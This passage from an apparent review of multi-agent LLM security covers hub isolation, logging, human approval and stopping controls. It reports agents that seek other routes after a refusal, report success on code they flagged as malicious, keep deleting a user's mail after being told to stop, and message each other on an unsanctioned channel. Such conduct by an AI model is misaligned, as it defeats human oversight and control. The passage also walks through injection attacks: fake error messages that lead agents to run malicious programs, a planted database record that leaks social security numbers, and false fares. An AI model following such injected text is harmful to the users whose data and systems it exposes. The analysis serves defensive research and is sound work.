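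Some of the attacks that raised no dialog may have failed for reasons other than isolation. Many attacks also failed on VanillaGPT, where Wu and colleagues found that the model had often recognised the injection and ignored it. GPT-4 may well have ignored many of the same attacks on IsolateGPT, but the results don't show how many of the remaining 92.4% failed for that reason.

The choice of attacks also affected the averages. On the original 1,054 attacks alone, VanillaGPT's rate works out to about 29% and IsolateGPT's dialog rate to about 11%. Adding attacks on the system's memory lowered both rates, because few of them worked on either system. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the prompts' descriptions of the data, which did not match how the memory stored it.

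All 122 dialogs carried a warning, which is encouraging because the hub never presented one of these attacks as a normal part of the task. But the benchmark made the attacks fairly easy to flag. Each user request needs only one app, so the hub's plan has no reason to include the app the attacker wants. The test gives little evidence about attacks that use a collaboration the user's task also needs, like the stranger's email in the budget example.

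Every case in the test contained an attack, so the test also can't show how often the hub warns about legitimate requests. A user who saw frequent false warnings might start to ignore the real ones. *AgentCap* addressed a similar gap by building 51 attack-free cases from the benchmark's 17 user tasks. It also counts completed attacks with and without its protection, so the two rates are directly comparable.

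### Attacks that stay inside one app

The attacks that IsolateGPT leaves out of scope may make up a large share of those an assistant faces. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), which presents a rival defence, tested its own implementation of IsolateGPT's design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages. It added attacks that plant false information or phishing links instead of instructions.

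At least one attack succeeded on 72.16% of the tasks with IsolateGPT's design, compared with 81.44% for an unprotected agent. The design raised four alerts across the whole set. The paper counted an attack as failed whenever an alert appeared, so users ignoring alerts cannot explain the result. Most of the attacks never triggered the check. Some injections caused harm using tools within the same app, and the design has no defence against false data.

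A test of a competitor's reimplementation is weaker evidence than a test of the original code, and the result depends on how the testers divided tools into apps. They put all the email tools in one app and all the cloud-drive tools in another, as most people would. Splitting email into one app that can only read and another that can only send would have given the hub a chance to stop more attacks, but it would also have produced more dialogs. The rival defence let no attacks through, but it raised 144 alerts on the same tasks.

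This result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' own test, which covered only attacks that cross from one app to another or reach into the system's memory. The result suggests that the boundary between apps is too coarse to be the only defence. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, which instead confines browser agents by checking their network requests. An agent can change a website only through such requests, so the check covers harmful actions within one site as well as between sites.

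### The cost in time and money

Isolation did not make the assistant less accurate. Wu and colleagues ran 103 harmless queries from LangChain's benchmarks on both systems. Both answered all 40 queries that used one app or several independent apps correctly. On the 21 queries that required apps to work together, both gave the right final answer 95% of the time and followed the expected steps 76% of the time. The other 42 queries involved extracting data from emails without using any app, and the two systems' answers were about equally close to the expected ones.

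IsolateGPT was slower, particularly when a query involved several apps:

| Type of query | Number | VanillaGPT, mean seconds | IsolateGPT, mean seconds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 22% |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 | 116% |
| Collaborating apps | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 99% |

The paper's headline figure is an overhead of under 30% for 75.73% of the queries, which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* repeats as "most queries". That is accurate, but 42 of the 103 queries used no app and so had little need of isolation. The last two rows, where the time doubled, are more informative for a system meant to let apps work together safely. At the 95th percentile, the added time was higher still, at 1.8 times the baseline.

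Nearly all the extra time went on planning and retrieving data from memory. In the queries with several independent apps, planning in the spokes took 54.0 of the 65.3 seconds, while planning and memory in the hub took about 6. The apps themselves ran in a few milliseconds. Each only typed a single letter of the alphabet, and a query could call up to 13 of them. Real apps would take longer to run, so the overhead would be a smaller share of the total.

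Some of the delay is avoidable. The tests started new spokes for each query, but a working system could keep spokes running and let them reuse information from earlier queries. Each spoke's model also had to plan from a list of every function in the system. Wu and colleagues suggest shortening that list and running some of the planning and memory work in parallel.

On a 10% sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as VanillaGPT. Models have become much cheaper since then, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o already cost about a twelfth as much as the version tested. Lower prices make isolation cheaper, but the ratio stays about the same as long as IsolateGPT makes the same additional calls to a model.

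The timing tests granted every permission automatically, so the 65.3 seconds include no time for a person to read a dialog and decide.

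## What can people see and stop at a hub?

IsolateGPT's permission dialog is one of several controls a hub can give the people responsible for a system of agents. Because every message passes through it, the hub can keep a single ordered log, check each sender's identity and permissions, and hold a risky action until a person approves it. The hub can also limit how often an agent acts, cut off one agent, or stop them all.

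With direct links, developers would have to build these controls into every agent or every link. Ten agents might keep ten separate logs, timestamped by unsynchronized clocks. An administrator who wanted to stop everything would have to reach each agent separately, including any that no longer followed commands.

### Tracing a wrong payment

A log entry should record the sender, recipient and content of a message. It should also record the permission the sender is using, the earlier message that prompted this one, and whether the hub forwarded, changed, held or blocked it.

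Suppose a small firm's assistant has an orchestrator, an email agent, a file agent and a payments agent. A user asks it to pay a printer's invoice, and £1,840 goes to the wrong account. The log might look like this:

| No. | From | To | Content | Authority | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Orchestrator | Pay the printer's invoice | User's login | None | Forwarded |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Email agent | Find the amount and account | Read mail | 1 | Forwarded |
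| 3 | Email agent | Orchestrator | £1,840, account ending 4471 | Reply to orchestrator | 2 | Forwarded |
| 4 | Orchestrator | File agent | Look up the printer's account | Read supplier list | 1 | Forwarded |
| 5 | File agent | Orchestrator | Account ending 2093 | Reply to orchestrator | 4 | Forwarded |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Payments agent | Pay £1,840 to account ending 4471 | Pay up to £2,000 | 3 | Forwarded after user approved |
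| 7 | Payments agent | Bank | Pay £1,840 to account ending 4471 | Pay up to £2,000 | 6 | Forwarded |

An investigator can start at entry 7 and work backwards. The payments agent followed the instruction in entry 6 and stayed within its £2,000 limit. The account number in that instruction came from the email agent's report in entry 3, so that is where the wrong number entered the system. The orchestrator already had the right number, from entry 5, when it ordered the payment.

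The log doesn't show why the email agent reported the wrong account. A fraudster may have sent a false invoice, or the agent may have misread a genuine one. To find out, the investigator needs the email itself, which the hub has only if the agent's calls to the mail server also pass through it.

The cause column is the hardest to fill in reliably. The hub can record which messages it delivered to the orchestrator before entry 6, but not which of them the model relied on. The orchestrator can report a cause, but its report may be wrong. Here the matching account number identifies the cause, but a paraphrased instruction would be harder to trace.

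The sender column is reliable only if the hub checks a credential. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, point out that current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow, so any process that answers in the email agent's place counts as the email agent. They see a particular risk when the system retries a failed call, because nothing checks that the same agent answers the second time.

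People can also use a log to discover that something did not happen. In one of the 147 recorded runs that Bappy and colleagues studied, an agent attributed its findings to a search agent, but the record contained no call to that agent. Someone who read only the answer could not have known this. An automated check can miss such problems too. All 147 runs received a perfect security score under the benchmark's own rubric, but Bappy and colleagues found exploitable weaknesses in 108 of them. Nobody was attacking these runs, though, so the perfect scores may have been accurate about what happened.

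### Can anyone find the faulty step?

Real logs are longer than the seven-entry payment log, and their errors are often matters of judgement, unlike its one obvious discrepancy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems to test whether language models could find the agent and step at fault. In this dataset, called Who&When, 126 runs come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each task, and 58 come from Magentic-One, the hub-and-spoke system described earlier.

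Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, because they had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes revisit the web pages it had used. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

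Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it spotted a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but it averaged only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

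Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated the whole-log test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They also tried a method in which the model first draws a map of how each agent's output affected later ones, then follows the map backwards and checks it against the log. None of the results below gave the model the correct answer to the original task:

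| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, map of influences | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model, and the map added another 7 to 9 percentage points. The Magentic-One columns are the most relevant here because they cover a real hub. The best method still picked the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten.

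Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the error in 84% of the generated teams' runs. This is a loose standard because those runs have at most ten steps, and a range of three steps either way can cover seven of them. Magentic-One's runs go up to 130 steps. In the 2025 tests, accuracy at finding the step with the error fell close to zero on the longest runs.

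Failures are hard to trace partly because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. They assembled 220 failures with the complete input to every step, the tool results, and the agents' instructions and settings. With this record, their main method identified the agent responsible for the failure 66% of the time and the step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy on the step to 33%.

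A hub therefore needs to log what it delivered to each agent as well as what each agent sent. This is especially important if a filter shortens the history passed between agents, as it can in OpenAI's handoffs.

Even with complete records, errors made early in a Magentic-One run were the hardest to locate. Chen and colleagues' method found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. This is a problem for hubs because Magentic-One's decisive errors were concentrated near the start, when its orchestrator plans and assigns the work. A bad plan may look reasonable until something fails much later.

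There may also not always be a single faulty step. Under the Who&When definition, the fault in the payment example is at entry 3, because a correct report from the email agent would have prevented the error. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to the step where a later component should have caught the mistake but didn't. They would choose entry 6 if the orchestrator's job included checking invoices against the supplier list.

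In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled 289 runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and compared them with all the experts' views, the match was close. That is probably good enough for a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but it helps less if two companies run the agents and must decide which of them pays for the loss.

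### What people miss in a full log

Developers of agent systems often show users each step as it happens. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a browser, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions.

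Twelve employees of a large technology company each supervised three agent tasks at once. Among runs without technical problems or timeouts, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A hub's log has the same weakness if it records an agent's report of an action without the result from the website.

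The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test such displays before relying on them.

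*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the record around what the user asked for, because a plain sequence of events leaves the user to work out which ones matter. In the payment example, this display might put the two account numbers side by side under the heading "pay the printer".

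### Approval before irreversible acts

People can't review every message, so designers try to ask them to review only actions with serious consequences. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. A person would review a payment to a new account, for example, but not a search of the supplier list.

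The person also needs the right information. In the example, the user approved a payment of £1,840 to an account ending in 4471. The request looked correct because the evidence of the mistake was in entry 5. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new difficulty with approving agents' actions, in addition to the familiar problem that people ignore dialogs. The hub carried both account numbers, so it could help by showing them together.

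Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approvals with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

People in one group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

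| How the system decided | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope prompts approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The groups with fewer prompts weren't more careful, so too many prompts can't be the only problem. The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests. The approval rates in the table aren't fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But this group blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions overall, even counting the ones its rules stopped.

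Some approvals may have reflected what people wanted. For example, 88% of those who decided every action allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which nobody had requested but few would mind. No real money was at stake, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. The experiment shows that people approve actions they didn't ask for, but the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so it doesn't show how people's care declines over weeks.

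Evidence on that decline comes mostly from user reports. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. They also noted that agents look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal, so one refusal may lead to further requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt gave too little information, and some involved both. For instance, a user who approves a prompt that shows only the command to run a script authorises whatever the script contains.

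One way to reduce an agent's permission prompts is to confine it to a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code produced 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox. The protection then depends on the sandbox's limits being set correctly. Another way is to let a language model approve actions, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents may have little or no control over how it does so.

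### How many alerts would be real?

A hub could also use a detector to flag suspicious messages for people to review. Because hostile messages are rare, most alerts can be false even when the detector is quite accurate.

Suppose a hub carries 10,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would then produce, on average:

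- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alerts
- 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 false alerts

That makes about 109 alerts, of which 8.7% (9.5 ÷ 109.4) are real. Catching every hostile message would raise this share only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, so an operator whose staff are overwhelmed should usually reduce false alarms first.

The hub could instead block every flagged message automatically. Nobody would have to read the alerts, but the hub would also block about 100 legitimate messages, some of which could be urgent.

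Sending the flagged messages to a second detector with the same error rates would leave about 9 real alerts and 1 false one. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same language model.

The time needed to review alerts depends on how carefully people check. Yan's participants who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, 109 alerts would take 15 minutes. At the 27 minutes per run that the Who&When experts needed, they would take about 50 hours. Quick checks are also likely to let attacks through. In Yan's second group, seven in ten prompts concerned an out-of-scope action, and people still approved nearly half of those actions.

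### Stopping a run in time

To intervene during a run, somebody has to notice a problem before the damage is done. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated methods could predict failure from the first part of a run. They scored each method by how often it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on coding tasks and from 0.54 to 0.65 on customer-service tasks. The better methods for coding tasks might help decide which runs a person should watch, but a hub that used the customer-service predictions to stop runs would interrupt many that would have succeeded.

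Developers can also keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Short runs are easier to supervise but lose some of the benefit of automation. Several people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running while they did something else, and one said it was hard to catch up after looking away.

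Rate limits give people more time to notice and stop a problem. If the payments agent may spend at most £2,000 an hour and somebody notices a problem within three hours, the loss should stay within about £6,000. The hub can enforce the limit by adding up payments, without analysing what any message means. The limit would not have prevented the single payment of £1,840, though.

Telling an agent to stop may not work, because the instruction is more text for the model to interpret. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A hub can enforce the stop in ordinary code by refusing to forward the agent's messages and withdrawing its credentials. The hub still can't halt a program that the agent has already started on another computer, so the administrator also needs a way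 to end that program.

Quarantining an agent does not remove the messages it has already sent. If the firm cut off the email agent after entry 3, the wrong account number would remain in the orchestrator's context window, and the payment could still go ahead. The hub would have to trace forwards through the causes recorded in the log to find which agents had received the bad information, then clear it from their contexts and any shared records, though this would not recover money the bank had already sent.

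Stopping every agent at once is simpler, but it can interrupt a task partway through. If the bank has made a payment but the payments agent hasn't recorded it, a restarted agent could pay again. Designers can avoid this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank reject repeats. They should also keep the stop control outside the orchestrator, so that it still works when the orchestrator's model is the problem.

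### Messages the hub never sees

All these controls depend on agents having no side channel outside the hub. Suppose the email agent had written the false account number to a shared folder, and the payments agent had read it there. Entry 6 could then contain the correct account number and entry 7 the wrong one. Even with an authentic and complete record of the hub's messages, an investigator would probably blame the payments agent. Quarantining the email agent at the hub would not stop other agents from reading its files.

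METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

A hub logs only the messages that pass through it, so operators need outside records to detect messages that bypass it. If the mail server sent a message or the bank made a payment with no matching entry in the hub's log, an agent has probably found another route. This comparison can reveal a side channel only if it leads to an action that another system recorded. It would miss two agents sharing a file, so the operator has to prevent that with storage and network permissions.

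## What happens when a hostile message reaches the hub's own language model?

When a hub contains a language model, a hostile message can influence the hub's decisions as well as those of the agent that first read it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, identify this as a confused deputy problem, which Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

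Suppose an office's printing service is allowed to write to any file because it has to save logs in many places. A clerk who isn't allowed to change the payroll file asks the service to print a page and save the log under the payroll file's name. Nobody has broken into the service, but it overwrites the payroll file because it checks only its own permission to write there, not the clerk's.

An orchestrator can make the same mistake whenever it reads a reply from a spoke. In the earlier budget example, the stranger who sent the hostile email has no authority over the file agent. The email agent reads the email and reports on the inbox, and the orchestrator treats the report as coming from one of its own agents. If the orchestrator then asks the file agent for the confidential documents, the file agent receives a routine instruction from its usual source. The stranger's request gains authority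 at each step, even though every message goes to a permitted recipient.

The orchestrator can't avoid the problem by ignoring its spokes, because it needs their reports to choose the next step.

### Three attacks on IsolateGPT's hub

In *ACE*, Li and colleagues attacked IsolateGPT, which runs each app in its own spoke. In their example, a user wants the fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue and has two ride-hailing apps, the honest Metro Hail and the malicious Quick Ride.

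| Attacker's aim | Location of the hostile text | Model that followed it | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the task early | Quick Ride's output | The hub's execution model | An error message and no fare |
| Falsify the rival's fare | Quick Ride's output | The hub's execution model | Quick Ride's normal fare and an inflated one for Metro Hail |
| Exclude the rival | Quick Ride's description | The hub's planner | Quick Ride's fare only |

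In the first attack, the hub ran Quick Ride, which returned a message claiming that all fare-calculating apps were compromised and served illegal purposes. The hub's model then ended the task without running Metro Hail and reported a technical issue to the user. Li and colleagues expected a secure system to show Metro Hail's fare and warn the user about Quick Ride. A hub should sometimes stop when an app reports danger, but here it acted on one app's claim about another without checking it.

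The second attack made Metro Hail look expensive, while the third removed it from the comparison. The planner reads the descriptions of the available apps together, and Quick Ride's description contained an instruction to leave Metro Hail out. The final answer didn't show that the hub had skipped an app.

Isolation could not have stopped the third attack, because the planner reads the app descriptions before any spoke starts. The attack works only if a hostile description gets past IsolateGPT's reviewers or the user installs the app from outside the store. The other two attacks would work even if every description were honest.

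Li and colleagues illustrate each attack with a single example. The examples establish that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

### Why an earlier fare attack failed

Wu and colleagues' fare attack on IsolateGPT failed because the instruction never left Quick Ride's spoke, where the model had no access to Metro Hail's fare.

Li and colleagues got their instruction from the spoke to the hub by having Quick Ride return it with a request to repeat it word for word. The spoke's model repeated it in its answer to the hub. The hub's model already had Metro Hail's fare in its context window, and it followed the instruction and reported a higher fare.

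According to Li and colleagues, the attack worked because IsolateGPT puts raw app output into the context of a model in the hub without checking it. The spokes keep the two apps apart while they run, but something has to read both fares to compare them. If a language model makes the comparison, text from both apps ends up in one context window, as it would in a system with no isolation.

The permission dialogs probably wouldn't have helped either, because there was no unexpected collaboration to flag. Neither app requested contact with the other, and the hub consulted both because the user wanted a comparison.

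This attack spread beyond the app where it began, so it falls within IsolateGPT's threat model. Wu and colleagues' test was sound for the attack they tried, but it did not cover an attacker who sent the hub instructions in the spoke's answer. Li and colleagues' own system prevents this by never letting a language model read an app's output.

### Hijacked control flow

The attacks on IsolateGPT mostly produced misleading answers. Triedman and colleagues used a similar weakness to make agents run malicious programs on the user's computer. They call the technique control-flow hijacking because it changes which agents the system uses and in what order.

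Agents in a multi-agent system produce content, but they also send status reports, error messages and progress updates that help the system decide what to do next. In one attack, a file or web page imitates an error message and implies that the user's computer must run a program before the content can be read. The agent that opened the file passes on the apparent error. The orchestrator treats it as an obstacle to the user's task and sends the program to an agent that can run code. Running the program would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

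Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks. One was AutoGen, which they ran with the Magentic-One orchestrator, with a simpler orchestrator called Selector, and with agents taking turns in a fixed order. The others were CrewAI and MetaGPT. For each combination of system and model, they tried two wordings of the user's request and three styles of false error, with ten runs of each variant. The table shows how often a malicious web page led the system to run the attacker's program:

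| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems, but the plain averages of the rows range from about 49% to 77%, so the individual results are a better guide.

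GPT-4o's results are the clearest example of a confused deputy. When the user asked directly for the malicious action, systems running GPT-4o never carried it out, and they explicitly refused 72% of the time. When the same kind of action appeared to be a way around an error, they carried it out in 58% to 90% of runs. Older injection templates, which don't imitate error messages, succeeded at most 1% of the time. A developer who tested only direct requests and those templates would have thought GPT-4o was safe.

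For three of the four models, the attack succeeded at least as often with a fixed agent order as with Magentic-One, even though no model chose the next agent. This complicates the case against orchestrators, because agents that share a history and can run code can mislead one another without an orchestrator.

One agent's refusal did not reliably protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning of the danger, and the code-running agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then gave the order to run it.

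A more capable orchestrator could also make an attack more likely to succeed. Triedman and colleagues tested data theft on CrewAI, using different models for the orchestrator and the other agents. When the other agents ran GPT-4o, theft through a local file succeeded in 37% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and 23% with GPT-4o mini. When the other agents ran GPT-4o mini, the figures were 65% and 42%. The researchers suggest that stronger orchestrators are better at completing the several steps the theft requires.

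All these models date from 2024. The newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in the next set of experiments, but the attack was different, so the results don't show whether these two models would resist a false error message.

### One hostile record and three agents

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that a single database record could defeat despite its access control. Access control seems a natural defence against a confused deputy because it stops people from getting data they have no right to see.

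Their system has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one, which holds employees' social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission. An attacker without permission can't get the numbers by asking, however they word the request, because the agent can't read them during that session.

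The attacker instead puts instructions in a department name in the public table and waits. Later, an employee who may read the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in. The attack then proceeds through all three agents:

1. The database agent reads the attacker's record while looking up the answer.
2. It follows the instructions and retrieves the social security numbers, which the access control permits because this user has permission.
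3. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a request to send them to the attacker's address.
4. The orchestrator tells the notification agent to send them.
5. The notification agent sends the email.

The access control worked as designed. It correctly confirmed that the user had permission, but the request came from the attacker.

Naik and colleagues tested five models with ten attacks, each in two versions, one where the attacker knew the database's layout and one where the attacker did not. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model (10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10). They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address, so a leak to a mistyped address counted as a failure.

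They report the results as the expected number of queries for a successful attack:

*E* = total runs ÷ successful runs, rounded up

If each question has the same independent probability *p* of causing a leak, the average wait for the first leak is 1/*p* questions. A lower *E* therefore means a more vulnerable system. In the table, the three numbers in each cell are for databases with 5, 20 and 100 employees:

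| Model | *E*, attacker knows the layout | *E*, attacker does not know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| o4-mini | 500, no leak, no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Each number summarises 500 runs. GPT-4.1's 42 corresponds to 12 leaks, or 2.4% of runs, while o4-mini's 500 corresponds to one leak. (The paper's appendix gives GPT-4.1 mini's last figure as 13 instead of 9.) Hiding the layout helped somewhat, especially with GPT-4.1, but it did not make the three most vulnerable models safe. Database size had no consistent effect.

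These averages include attacks that rarely worked, so they understate what a well-informed attacker could do. When the attacker didn't know the layout, the attack combining several persuasive tactics needed 10 to 17 queries on GPT-4.1, compared with 34 to 56 on average.

On the other hand, all five test questions concerned departments, the field that held the attacker's record. If staff mostly asked about other things, the database agent would read the record less often and leak less. The attacks also disrupted ordinary answers, which might alert someone. GPT-4.1 answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly without an attack, but 62% to 78% with one.

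Even a low leak rate can matter in a busy office. Naik and colleagues point out that at one leak per 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days if each person asks one relevant question a day. The probability of at least one leak over those 500 questions would be 1 − (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 63%.

### What Claude Sonnet 4's result covers

Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in its 3,000 runs. If the runs were independent, its leak rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for these attacks.

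The result did not hold for a slightly different attack. Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and changed the instructions so that the system would copy the private data into the public table. When the attacker knew the database layout, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data about once every 9 to 12 queries. In the logs, its database agent flagged the hostile record as suspicious in the email version but treated a nearly identical record as a genuine obstacle in the copying version. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model's training against phishing made it wary of unfamiliar email addresses, though they did not test this.

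In tests that mixed models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 running the other agents, four of the six settings produced no leak, and the most vulnerable needed 84 queries. With the two models swapped, a leak took only 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini, as the database agent, paraphrased the attacker's instructions and obscured their purpose, so the message that reached Claude Sonnet 4 showed little sign of an attack. Using a stronger model only in the hub may therefore give less protection than using it where the system first reads outside text.

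The copying attack also allows a comparison between a database agent that answers the user directly and one that answers through an orchestrator. Across five models, three database sizes and two versions of the attacks, adding the orchestrator lowered the expected number of queries in 23 of 30 comparisons, raised it in five and made no difference in two. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for three of the five increases. Some of the differences rest on one or two leaks, so the count is better evidence that the orchestrator did not protect reliably than that it did harm.

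All five models now have successors. The studies below tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but using different attacks, so their results can't be compared directly with these.

### Injection rates between agents and through the orchestrator

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared several ways of attacking one system. They built an assistant for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and five specialist agents, and tried 14 types of attack with 50 hostile texts each. They counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

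| Route | Types of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% |
| Tool results and descriptions | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 3 | 28% |

The attacks on the orchestrator made it send work to the wrong agent (32%), combine results incorrectly (28%) or keep a compromised task running (24%). The table's 28% and 31% are too close to show that either route is safer, since they come from only 150 and 200 hostile texts. The categories also overlap, because two of the four types of attack on messages between agents targeted the orchestrator too.

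Paul and Nandy tried each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, but reported only the highest of the three success rates. The table therefore shows the worst case among these older models, and an average system running one of them would have done better. Paul and Nandy also kept refining texts that failed in early rounds, which raises the rates but is closer to what a real attacker would do.

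They report that adding cryptographic signatures and a record of each message's origins cut successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The signatures alone are unlikely to explain this drop. If the email agent accepts a stranger's instructions and repeats them to the orchestrator, it will sign that message like any other. The signature proves that the email agent sent the message, but the orchestrator also needs the record of origins to show that the content came from a stranger.

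### Accepting one agent's answer

An orchestrator can also fail without following a hostile instruction, by accepting a false answer. Bappy and colleagues call one form of this consensus poisoning, in which the orchestrator accepts a single agent's result without asking another agent to check it. Language models tend to state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so the wording is of little use for detecting errors.

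Bappy and colleagues tested this on a ten-agent system that included a planner, two researchers, a reviewer and a critic. They fed the orchestrator false plans and forged approvals from the reviewer and critic. The attack succeeded in 79% to 83% of runs, with little difference between GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. These models are newer than those in the *OMNI-LEAK* tests, though Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.

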